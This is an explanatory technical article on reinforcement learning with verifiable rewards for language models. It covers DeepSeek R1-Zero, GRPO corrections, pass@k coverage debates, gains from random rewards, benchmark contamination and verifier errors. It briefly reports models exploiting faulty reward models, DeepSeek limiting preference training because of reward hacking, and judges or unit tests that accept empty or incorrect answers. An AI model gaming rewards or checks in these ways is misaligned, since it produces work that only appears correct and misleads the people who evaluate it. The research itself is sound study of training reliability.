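DeepSeek applied GRPO on a much larger scale in 2025. Its researchers trained one model, R1-Zero, directly from the pretrained DeepSeek-V3 model, without first showing it any example solutions. They suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model tried. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the reward was the sum of two parts with equal weight:

$$R=R_{\text{accuracy}}+R_{\text{format}}$$

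For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a specified form, such as inside a box, so that a rule could extract it and compare it with the answer key. For programming problems, its program had to pass a set of tests. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* reports a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The format reward went to responses that enclosed their reasoning in a pair of tags. The prompt asked for reasoning followed by an answer but did not suggest any strategy, such as checking one's work.

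In GRPO, once every response in a group has the right format, subtracting the mean cancels the format reward, and only correctness affects the advantages. Before then, format can have a large effect. Suppose the format and correctness rewards are each 0 or 1, all eight responses in a group are wrong, and one of them lacks the tags. Seven responses get a total reward of 1 and the other gets 0, so those seven wrong answers each have an advantage of +0.38, the same as seven correct answers would have in a correctly formatted group with one wrong answer.

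DeepSeek did not use a learned reward model for reasoning tasks, either to judge answers or to judge individual steps. Its researchers had observed that models exploit the faults of such reward models during large-scale reinforcement learning. Translation systems trained on BLEURT had exploited its faults in the same way. Retraining a reward model to correct its faults would also take a lot of computing and complicate the process. DeepSeek therefore limited training to tasks that a simple program can grade.

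R1-Zero's responses were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek began training on thousands of readable examples and added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance. R1 also had to handle requests whose answers no rule can check, so its last training stage used reward models for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them led to reward hacking.

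### R1-Zero's results and the computing behind them

The preprint of January 2025 reports that R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. The version published in *Nature* that September gives the same starting score but a final score of 77.9%, a difference of about two of the exam's 30 problems. Both final scores are averages over repeated attempts. When the researchers took the most common of many sampled answers, the score was 86.7% in both versions.

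AIME has since become much less useful for telling the strongest models apart, because by late 2026 they had largely solved tests of this kind. Researchers still used it to compare training methods on small models, and they preferred new editions of the competition because a model might have seen older problems and their answers in its training data. One 2-billion-parameter model in a study described below scored 14.6% on AIME 2026 after ordinary GRPO training.

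*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each using 16 responses to each of 32 problems, or about 5.3 million responses in total. The computing per response grew during training as R1-Zero went from short derivations to responses of hundreds or thousands of tokens, in which it checked earlier steps and tried other approaches. Its accuracy improved over the same period. At step 8,200 the researchers raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped.

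The rise from 15.6% to 77.9% therefore reflects both the computation used in training and the extra work the trained model does on each problem. Sampling more answers and taking a vote among them uses computation in a third way and adds several more points. Researchers can't tell from a single run how accuracy depends on each of the three, or how far it would rise with more computation of each kind. They are trying to make such training more predictable. *Predictable GRPO* (2026), for example, proposes an explicit formula for how training progresses.

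DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 batches, so the model had been updated 15 times by the time it trained on the last batch. This made clipping important, but for the first stage of training R1 the researchers set ε to 10, which let a ratio rise to 11 before it was clipped. They report that a low value removes the gradient from many tokens and harms performance, while a high value can make training unstable. Their formula also applies the ratio to a whole response instead of a single token. Small changes in each token's probability multiply over a long response, so a limit of 1.2 would be far more restrictive for a whole response than for a single token.

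### Corrections to GRPO

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, reports that R1 made RLVR popular and that most open reasoning models now rely on it. Researchers found that several parts of GRPO's formula pull training away from the expected reward. Two variants from 2025, Dr. GRPO and DAPO, made most of the standard corrections.

**Dividing by the standard deviation.** Without this division, each problem affects the gradient in proportion to ∇p, where p is the chance of solving it. That is what maximising the average accuracy requires. With the division, and in very large groups, the weight of a problem becomes

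$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

which is 2 for a problem that the model solves half the time and about 10 for one that it solves 1% of the time. The effect is smaller in practice, because most small groups for such a hard problem contain no success at all. For groups of eight the average weights are 1.9 and 2.6.

The formula is symmetrical, so a problem that the model solves 99% of the time gets the same extra weight as one that it solves 1% of the time. Extra weight may be desirable for the hard problem, as in the argument for maximising log p, but the model has little left to learn from the easy one. The division also ignores the size of the differences in reward. If all eight responses are wrong and one of them loses 0.01 for being too long, that response gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as the only wrong answer among eight would get. Dr. GRPO drops the division, which gives the last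 two columns of the table above.

**Dividing by length.** GRPO averages over the tokens of each response before it averages over responses, so long wrong responses get a weaker penalty per token than short ones. If two wrong responses both have an advantage of −0.58, each token has a weight of −0.00058 in a response of 1,000 tokens, but only −0.000058 in one of 10,000. Among correct responses, short ones get a stronger push per token. The policy gradient itself adds up the tokens without dividing by length, and Dr. GRPO returns to that. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so all tokens in the group count equally.

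This bias could make wrong answers grow longer during training even if the extra length does not help, so it may be a reason for caution about the longer responses that accompany RLVR. The bias doesn't necessarily explain R1-Zero's longer responses, because the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each response as a unit and does not divide by its length.

**Groups with a single reward.** When a group of responses to one problem is all right or all wrong, it has no reward gradient but still takes up space in the batch. If half of 64 groups are uniform in this way, the gradient is as noisy as one from 32 groups. Many groups are all wrong early in training and all right near the end. DAPO discards uniform groups and samples other problems until the batch is full. This keeps the gradient estimate equally precise throughout training but requires generating more responses. It does not help the model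 learn from problems it never solves.

Gupta and Joshi also cite a finding that GRPO underestimates advantages on hard problems and overestimates them on easy ones, because it learns only from groups that contain both correct and incorrect answers. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, the correct baseline is 0.05, and a success deserves an advantage of 0.95 before division by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight, however, one success raises the mean to at least 0.125, so the advantage is at most 0.875. If the model solves the problem 95% of the time, a group with one failure has a mean of 0.875, and each success gets an advantage of 0.125 instead of 0.05. Larger groups reduce both errors.

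DAPO makes two further changes. It removes the KL penalty, and it clips less strictly when a token's probability is rising. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* uses DAPO's usual limits, 0.8 and 1.28. The higher upper limit is most useful for unlikely tokens. With a limit of 1.2, ten rounds of sampling can raise a token's probability from 0.01 to at most 0.062. With a limit of 1.28, they can raise it to 0.118. A token that starts at 0.9 can't gain much under either limit.

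A response cut off at the length limit might have reached the right answer with more tokens, so counting it as wrong adds noise to the reward. Gupta and Joshi report that leaving these responses out of training helps when the limit is short but not when it is long.

### Credit for individual tokens

Even with these corrections, every token in a response shares one advantage. In a 3,000-token derivation, the word "let" gets as much credit as the decisive step. As explained earlier, this adds noise to the policy gradient but does not bias it. PPO's value network gives each token its own baseline, but GRPO drops that network to save memory. Several methods from 2026 aim to replace it with something that uses less memory.

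*Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such method, MCPO, which weights each token according to the margin between the probabilities of the two most likely next tokens. When those probabilities are 0.98 and 0.01, the model has practically no choice to make, but when they are 0.45 and 0.40, the choice may decide where the derivation goes. MCPO gives tokens with a margin of 0.9 or more a weight of 1, those with a margin of 0.3 or less a weight of 4, and the rest intermediate weights. It then rescales the weights so that they average 1 over the response.

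For three tokens with margins of 0.98, 0.60 and 0.20, the weights are 1, 2 and 4. If the response is correct, the tokens get 0.43, 0.86 and 1.71 times its advantage, so the token with the smallest margin gets the most credit. If the advantage is negative, the order reverses and the token with the largest margin gets the largest penalty. The trainer already computes the probabilities, so the method doesn't need a second network or an additional pass through the model.

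Liu and colleagues compared MCPO with GRPO on a 2-billion-parameter model, training each on five different selections of 2,048 problems. They used six sets of competition problems for the test:

| | GRPO | MCPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 29.4% | 36.0% |
| AIME 2026 | 14.6% | 21.2% |
| Average answer length (tokens) | 1,208 | 3,275 |

MCPO did better on all five selections, by an average of 6.55 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 9.0). A 4-billion-parameter model gained an average of 4.75 points over three selections, too few to be conclusive. Most of the improvement came from problems GRPO solved some of the time. The smaller model gained about 12 points in the two middle groups of difficulty, compared with 2.6 on problems it had never solved and 1.1 on those it had solved more than three quarters of the time.

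It is less certain that better credit for tokens caused the gain. Training runs that produced longer answers scored higher, whichever method they used, and MCPO's answers were nearly three times as long. In two of the GRPO runs, answers averaged only 652 and 831 tokens, and MCPO had its largest advantage on those two selections of problems. Part of its success may therefore come from keeping the model from settling on very short answers in a training run of only 200 steps. Liu and colleagues say that separating the two effects would require a GRPO model that trains for longer or writes answers of the same length.

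On-policy distillation uses a stronger teacher model to reward each token in the student's response. The reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for that token to the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gave it 0.8, the reward is log 2, or +0.69. If the teacher gave it 0.2, the reward is −0.69. These rewards don't depend on whether the answer is right, so an unusual step in a correct solution can receive a negative reward.

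*On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* combines the two signals. It keeps only the positive token rewards in a correct response and only the negative ones in a wrong response, and sets the rest to zero. The student therefore gets no penalty for the token with a teacher probability of 0.2 if the answer is right. On six reasoning benchmarks, this method did better than distillation without the answer check. It needs a capable teacher, which the developers of the strongest models may not have.

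Li, Yavuz and Joty (2026), in *RISE*, construct a teacher from the student's own progress. They first update the model with an answer-based reward, compare it with the version before the update, and extrapolate the change to get a prediction of a later, better model. One version multiplies the change in log-probabilities by a factor β greater than 1:

$$p_{\text{future}}\;\propto\;p_{\text{before}}\left(\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}\right)^{\beta}$$

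Suppose there are two possible next tokens, and the update raises the probability of the first from 0.4 to 0.5. With β = 2, the extrapolated model gives it 0.6. The student then learns to match the extrapolated probabilities at every token of its own responses. This turns one grade per response into a target for each token, but the targets can only extend the change that the answer-based update already made. If that update was mostly noise, extrapolation amplifies the noise. Li and colleagues report better results than with answer-based training alone in mathematics, science, programming and tasks with several rounds of interaction, though training took 1.3 to 1.6 times as long.

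*Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* uses token-level comparisons to change what the model samples. It requires a version of the same model that has already been through reward training. As the new model writes a response, the method finds tokens to which the new model gives a much higher probability than the trained version does, and replaces them with the trained version's choices. It does this for only one response in each group of 16, only during the first 60 training steps, and uses that response only if its answer is correct. On AIME 2024, the new model learned in fewer steps and reached higher accuracy than with DAPO. The saving looks smaller when the computation used to train the first model is included, so the method makes most sense for developers who already have such a model.

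## What training on correctness adds to a model, 2025–2026

Training on correct answers raises the share of problems a model solves in one attempt. The model may have learned to solve new problems, or it may just produce more often the solutions it already found now and then. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p,

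$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

and a benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model, meaning the model before reward training, solves each 5% of the time. The trained model solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other.

| Samples per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |
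| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

The trained model is nine times as accurate, but from 14 samples on the base model solves more of the test.

Since nobody knows p exactly, researchers draw n responses to a problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often k responses picked at random from the n would include a correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k\approx 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

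With two correct responses out of eight, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%.

### Base models that overtake trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base and reward-trained versions of Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They used six mathematics benchmarks, from GSM8K to AIME 2024, and drew between 128 and 1,024 responses per problem. The trained models did better with few attempts per problem (small k), but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, one of the six, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, even trained models that started up to 30 points ahead eventually fell behind. Programming problems and geometry problems with diagrams showed the same pattern.

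They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO, on 2,000 competition problems, and followed both measures:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement on new problems came in the first 150 steps, with almost no drop in pass@256. The next 300 steps added 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones, and pass@256 on new problems fell by more than 4 points.

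Yue and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, while a trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. They also had the base model score the trained model's responses to two AIME problems, and it gave them probabilities as high as those of its own most typical responses. They conclude that training makes the model choose good solutions more often but adds no new ones, so the base model limits what the trained model can solve. In contrast, a Qwen model trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, stayed above its base model at every k they tested.

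Some of their own results are less clear-cut. All six policy-gradient algorithms they compared had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). On the new problems in the table above, three of the six matched or slightly exceeded the base model. Short training runs seem to barely change coverage, the share of problems a model can solve in many attempts, but there is stronger evidence that longer runs shrink it.

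### Objections to large k

A model can reach a right answer by luck, and the chance of this grows with the number of samples. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that made 1,024 random guesses per problem would get 64% of the problems right at least once. Yue and colleagues therefore read the derivations behind rare successes. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 problems at least once but less than 5% of the time, and it had written at least one valid derivation for 24 of them. On AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the model could guess without reasoning. The base model had a valid derivation for five of the six hard problems they could judge clearly, and the trained model had one for four of its own six. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the base model's lead on GSM8K, but six AIME problems are too few to rule it out for hard competitions. The programming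 results help here because a program is very unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by luck.

The choice of k also affects which problems count as solvable. A model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time has only a 23% chance of solving it at least once in 256 samples, so the test may miss problems the model can solve. If k is large enough, even random tokens will include a proof, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. Raising the success rate from 0.1% to 50% barely changes the chance of at least one success in 10,000 samples, although it makes a useless model useful to someone who wants an answer.

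Large k matters in practice when a program or a person can check the candidates. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) reports that this took a search through many candidate proofs. In such work one success is enough, so a model that no longer produces rare good ideas is less likely to succeed.

### Longer training and curricula

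The experiments behind the ceiling argument used models of up to 32 billion parameters and mostly short training runs. *ProRL* (2025) reports that longer, carefully controlled training can extend what a model solves. Among other measures, it periodically replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with the current model, so that the penalty didn't permanently tie the model to its starting point.

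Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, started from the fact that a problem with only failed samples has no gradient in GRPO. A model therefore can't learn from exactly the problems that lie beyond its ceiling. Their remedy has three steps, which they repeated three times:

1. Sample 256 responses to each training problem and sort the problems by how many samples the first success took.
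2. Pick ten problems that the model rarely solves and ten that it just fails to solve, have a stronger model write out solutions, and train on these by likelihood.
3. Run GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty.

They tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. Ordinary GRPO lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points, while the curriculum raised it by 9.8. Counting a problem once for each model that missed it, the base models left 538 problems unsolved after 256 samples. The curriculum-trained models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 others that the base models had solved.

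This shows that training that includes rewards can get past the base model's limit at k = 256, but not that rewards alone can, because a teacher supplied solutions in every round, and Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a teacher extends coverage. Some of the starting scores are also oddly low. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved only 15.2% of MATH-500 in one attempt, less than half of plain Qwen2.5-7B's score in Yue and colleagues' tests. If it was failing to present its answers properly or to finish in time, some of the solutions counted as new may be ones it could already work out.

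Results also vary widely between models around the average of −0.5. Ordinary GRPO cut Llama's pass@256 on MATH-500 from 73.6% to 55.4%, but it raised Qwen3-8B's on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, a larger gain than the curriculum produced. The Qwen3-8B gain is hard to reconcile with a general ceiling, unless that gain also comes from presentation.

### Why the expected reward ignores variety

A model's expected reward on a problem is the total probability it assigns to correct responses. A model that splits 90% probability evenly between two correct solutions has the same expected reward as one that gives all 90% to one of them, so the objective does not penalize dropping the second solution in favor of the first.

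Training favours the correct solution that is already more probable. Suppose solutions A and B are both correct, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and a wrong response C has a probability of 0.6. The expected reward J is 0.4, so the formula p(R − J) from the earlier example gives a gradient of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for A's logit and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for B's. Both solutions become more probable relative to C, but A also becomes more probable relative to B.

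Losing B does no harm on this one problem, since pass@k depends only on the total. It does harm if B's approach is the only one that works on some other problem. For example, B might draw a diagram where A sets up equations. The same parameters produce both approaches, so training that strengthens one on common problems can make the model less likely to use the other on rare problems that need it. The objective J can still rise when this happens. In the two-problem test at the start, training gained 85 points on one problem and lost 5 on the other, which is a clear improvement in J.

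Lower randomness in the output only partly explains why the trained model's pass@k is below the base model's. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as varied, token by token, as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding a small KL penalty, which should keep the model near its starting point, left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

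### Training for coverage

One could put pass@k itself into the objective. Its gradient for one problem is

$$\nabla\big[1-(1-p)^k\big]=k\,(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p$$

Training on pass@10 gives a weight of 6.3 to a problem that the model solves 5% of the time and 0.02 to one that it solves half the time. Under J, both have a weight of 1. Training on pass@10 therefore puts little weight on a problem once ten samples are likely to include a success, which preserves coverage but leaves single answers unreliable. Maximising log p, as *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* recommends, is a compromise. In the expansion of log p given earlier, the term (1 − p)^k is the chance that k samples all fail, so log p combines pass@1, pass@2 and so on, with less weight on larger k.

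Vector Policy Optimization, a method from 2026, gives each response several rewards instead of one and trains the model to write sets of candidates that cover different trade-offs among those rewards. Hayes and colleagues report that it raises pass@k but lowers pass@1.

Their own proposal keeps the ordinary reward and changes the search. Evolution strategies make many copies of the model, add random noise ε to the parameters of each copy, and score the copies on the task. The model then moves towards the noise that scored well:

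$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\hat r_n\,\varepsilon_n$$

Here N is the number of copies, α the learning rate and r̂ₙ the rescaled reward of copy n. The method needs no backpropagation. It maximises the average reward of slightly altered models, so it favours parameters that still do well after small changes. Hayes and colleagues argue that such parameters support a wider range of solutions.

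They trained Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K with both methods. Policy gradients typically gave the better pass@1, and evolution strategies were ahead for k above 2. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they counted the problems that each trained model gained or lost compared with the base model:

| Benchmark | Evolution strategies: gained | Lost | Policy gradient: gained | Lost |
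|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| Olympiad Bench | 56 | 15 | 33 | 49 |
| Minerva | 22 | 6 | 16 | 40 |

The model trained with evolution strategies also gained more problems than the policy-gradient model, so it did not preserve coverage simply by learning less. The policy-gradient model came from another group, so differences in training could account for some of the gap. On more than a quarter of the problems it lost, the policy-gradient model gave almost the same wrong answer every time, which further sampling can't fix. Its most common answer was also less accurate than the base model's on two of the three benchmarks with many samples to vote on. Narrow coverage can therefore hurt even users who have no verifier and rely on a vote.

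The policy-gradient model nonetheless solved 52 problems that the base model had not. These problems are evidence against the claim that reward training never goes beyond what the base model can do, although the base model might have solved some of them with more samples.

### Gains from random rewards

If training mostly brings out what a model can already do, the reward may not need to carry much information. Gupta and Joshi report an extreme case from *Spurious Rewards* (2025), in which Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using random rewards. The model gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 when trained with true rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

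The result is similar to that of the translation system that improved with a constant reward. GRPO's subtraction of the mean cancels a constant reward but not random ones. Random rewards still shouldn't teach the model anything on average, because the advantage is independent of the response and averages zero, which makes the expected policy gradient zero. Researchers have proposed four explanations for the gain.

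### Clipping

Shao and colleagues suspected that GRPO's clipping rule makes random rewards strengthen whatever the model already does most. Once a token's probability has passed a clipping limit, a random reward can only push it back. With ε = 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2 times the probability at which the token was sampled. A token sampled at 0.5 can pass either limit, but one sampled at 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02 and can only pass the lower one, since a probability cannot exceed 1. Clipping can therefore lead to this token being pushed back up after a large fall, but never back down. In Qwen's case, they thought the behavior being strengthened was a useful habit of reasoning in computer code.

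Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, switched clipping off to test whether it explains the gains from random rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved in many runs when trained on random rewards, while runs with clipping sometimes got worse. When clipping was on, it affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They also calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is weaker evidence than the runs, because the unclipped part averages out to zero over many updates, while the correction may not.

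Clipping made the model's output less varied, and without it variety increased. Accuracy could rise in both cases, so reduced variety can't be the general explanation for the gains either.

### Memorised problems

MATH-500 was public before Qwen2.5 was trained. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases, and Llama 3.1 8B in 3.8%. The Qwen model also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. Neither model completed any problems from the May 2025 version of the LiveMathBench mathematics benchmark. Qwen completed 20% of the problems from AIME 2024 and none from AIME 2025. This is benchmark contamination, the presence of test problems in the training data. If the model has stored the answers, even a meaningless training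 update may be enough to make it produce them.

For a clean test, Wu and colleagues randomly generated arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps. Models rarely get the long decimal answers exactly right, so the reward falls gradually as the error grows. For example, an answer that is off by 0.5 when the true value is about 8,586 gets a reward of 0.75. Qwen improved steadily with this reward and ended up scoring higher than the best of 16 samples from the starting model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains that faded on the longer problems, and inverted rewards ruined the model's performance.

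Researchers also found a simpler source of apparent gains, the prompt format. Qwen's base models score much lower when the prompt uses the official chat template, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Training runs usually start from that lower score, so much of the improvement on MATH-500 only restored the performance the model already had without the template.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked inside the model for signs of recall. They took versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from successive stages of training on incorrect rewards and measured perplexity on MATH-500. The answers became more predictable to the model, while the text as a whole became less so. In Llama and OLMo, both became less predictable. They traced the effect mainly to layers 18 to 20 by copying internal signals from the trained model into the base model, and they could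 raise or lower the gains by strengthening or weakening certain units in those layers. However, they classified a question as memorised if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what they set out to show.

Contamination is well established for Qwen and MATH-500, but it doesn't explain every case. Minerva was one of the two benchmarks on which Yan and colleagues saw the largest changes from such training, yet Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.4% of Minerva's problems. Besides being new, the arithmetic test differs from MATH-500 in having no words to interpret and no choice of method, so random updates may have fewer habits to bring out.

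### Model strength

Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit from random rewards because most of their responses are right, so the rewards seldom go to wrong ones. A version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training on random rewards without clipping, before the run became unstable. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller model that may have seen the same test problems, did not gain as much. When Chen and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on old AIME problems, which it mostly gets wrong, its accuracy fluctuated without improving.

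The distilled Llama is not a clean counterexample to contamination, since Chen and colleagues say that both its base model and its teacher show signs of having seen MATH-500. Their theory has a gap as well. For a group of G responses with c correct ones, they calculate that random rewards cost the correct responses an average advantage of

$$\frac{c\,(G-c)}{G}$$

compared with true rewards. For 16 responses this is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But it is also 1.75 when only 2 are correct, so small losses aren't special to strong models. The formula equals the entire advantage that true rewards would have given, which means that random rewards give correct responses no net push at all. It can explain why a strong model's accuracy stays steady under random rewards, but not why it should rise.

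### What a model can already reach

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the model from its responses. OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, has published checkpoints, which are copies saved during its original training. Mao and colleagues chose one from the end of general pretraining and one from just after, when the developers had begun to add selected, task-focused data. Each checkpoint wrote a set of responses to newly generated school-level arithmetic problems. They assigned random rewards and trained both checkpoints on exactly the same responses and rewards, 16 times for each combination:

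| Responses written by | Mean gain, earlier checkpoint | Mean gain, later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later checkpoint | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set. The share of correct answers among the responses can't explain the difference, because both checkpoints were trained on the same responses. Leaked test problems can't fully explain it either, because the problems were new.

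Mao and colleagues then tested OLMo-2 at several stages of its development. An early checkpoint, after 34 billion tokens of text, gained almost nothing from true or random rewards. At the end of pretraining, true rewards added 79.5 points to a starting accuracy of 2.5%, and random rewards added 4.3. Slightly later in the model's development, random rewards added 26.8 points on average. They take the response to random rewards as a measure of what a model is ready to do but doesn't yet do reliably.

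In another experiment they replaced the questions with random tokens, so the model had no mathematics to learn from. When the prompt still asked the model to solve a maths problem and give the answer in a set form, random rewards could raise its accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without that instruction, accuracy never went above 23%. The updates probably strengthened the model's response to a request for a worked answer rather than its arithmetic.

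The 68.5% figure comes from the best of 32 runs, and results varied widely. Over twelve checkpoints from this stage of OLMo-2's training, the mean change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and was above 10 at only three. At the checkpoint with the 26.8-point gain, four of eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four must have gained little or lost ground. Picking the best run by its test score also reintroduces the correct answers, because the selection acts as a reward. The mean is the fairer measure, and by that measure random rewards sometimes help a model that is ready for them but often don't.

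No single explanation covers all of these results. Recall of test problems is the best-supported explanation for much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, and adaptation to the prompt format also contributes. For OLMo-2's results on new problems, an explanation closer to Mao and colleagues' seems necessary, but they don't explain why random updates would push a model towards its better habits more often than away from them.

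### Controls for a claim of improvement

A rise in accuracy on MATH-500 after training a Qwen model is now weak evidence for a new training method. The rise needs to be compared with the mean gain from otherwise identical runs that use random rewards, repeated with several random seeds. In Shao and colleagues' results, true rewards gained 7.7 points more than random rewards. That difference is only a rough estimate of what true rewards add, since the two kinds of training may have fixed some of the same faults.

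A fair comparison tests the starting model with its best prompt format. A training run that rewards only format would show how much of the gain comes from presentation. Wu and colleagues recommend testing models from more than one family, on problems the models can't have seen because they are either generated or newer than the training data. Switching to a newer Qwen isn't enough, because Wu and colleagues found similar memorisation in Qwen3, as did Yan and colleagues.

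Showing that training has taught a model to solve new kinds of problems requires, besides accuracy, pass@k over a wide range of k, counts of the problems gained and lost, and a reading of the derivations behind the rare successes. If a teacher model supplied any solutions, it also requires a run that uses those solutions without reward training.

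## What happens when the verifier is wrong, 2025–2026

Real verifiers fall between random rewards, which carry no information about correctness, and a perfect answer check. They produce false positives, accepting wrong responses, and false negatives, rejecting correct ones. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of such errors and concluded that their effect on training depends less on how often they occur than on whether the model can learn to trigger them.

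### How often verifiers err

Programs that check mathematical answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. To measure this, Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, took 4,990 reference answers and rewrote them in ways that can't change their value, such as adding a full stop. Any rejection is then certainly a mistake. Two of the four checkers were versions of Math-Verify, a widely used open library, with different settings:

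| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted |
|---|---|
| String rules from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% |
| Exact match, then approximate number, then algebra | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, default settings | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% |

Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures for the default version of Math-Verify, which could accept an expression and then reject the same expression followed by a full stop. The three-stage checker returned no verdict on 12.7% of equivalent answers and judged the rest correctly. It also allows a relative error of 1 in 10,000, so it wrongly accepted every answer that was off by one when the true value was 10,000 or more.

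These figures are not error rates for a training run, because models add stray full stops less often than Xin's program did. Xin also scored each checker only on the kinds of rewriting it is meant to handle, so the four test sets differ somewhat. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers accept 86% to 93% of correct model-written answers in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% in general science.

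One cited audit found that 38.5% of the responses a rule-based checker had rejected were correct. This figure is a share of rejections, though some papers quote it as a false-negative rate. If a model is right 80% of the time and the checker rejects all of its wrong answers and 15% of its correct ones, the false-negative rate is 15%, but 12 of every 32 rejections, or 37.5%, are mistakes.

Unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs, tend to err by accepting incorrect programs. According to Gupta and Joshi, the original tests in MBPP, a set of short Python problems, accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected, though only about half of those programs were wrong. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs, an automated attacker found an incorrect repair that passed the tests.

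Language models used as judges also tend to accept answers too readily. Some approve a response consisting only of a colon. When researchers submitted single symbols or stock opening phrases in place of answers, the average false-positive rate was 6% for OpenAI's o1 and 80.6% for Llama-3-70B. On MATH-500, a rule-based checker had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, while a language-model verifier had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives.

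### Random errors

Suppose that a verifier accepts any wrong response with probability a and rejects any correct one with probability b, whatever the response contains. If the model is right with probability p, its average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p\,(1-b)+(1-p)\,a=a+(1-a-b)\,p$$

The constant a has no gradient, which leaves

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R]=J\,\nabla p,\qquad J=1-a-b$$

This factor J is Youden's index, a standard measure of a test's accuracy, and is unrelated to the expected reward J(θ). *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves the same relation for individual rewards. As long as J is positive, random errors shrink the average gradient without changing its direction.

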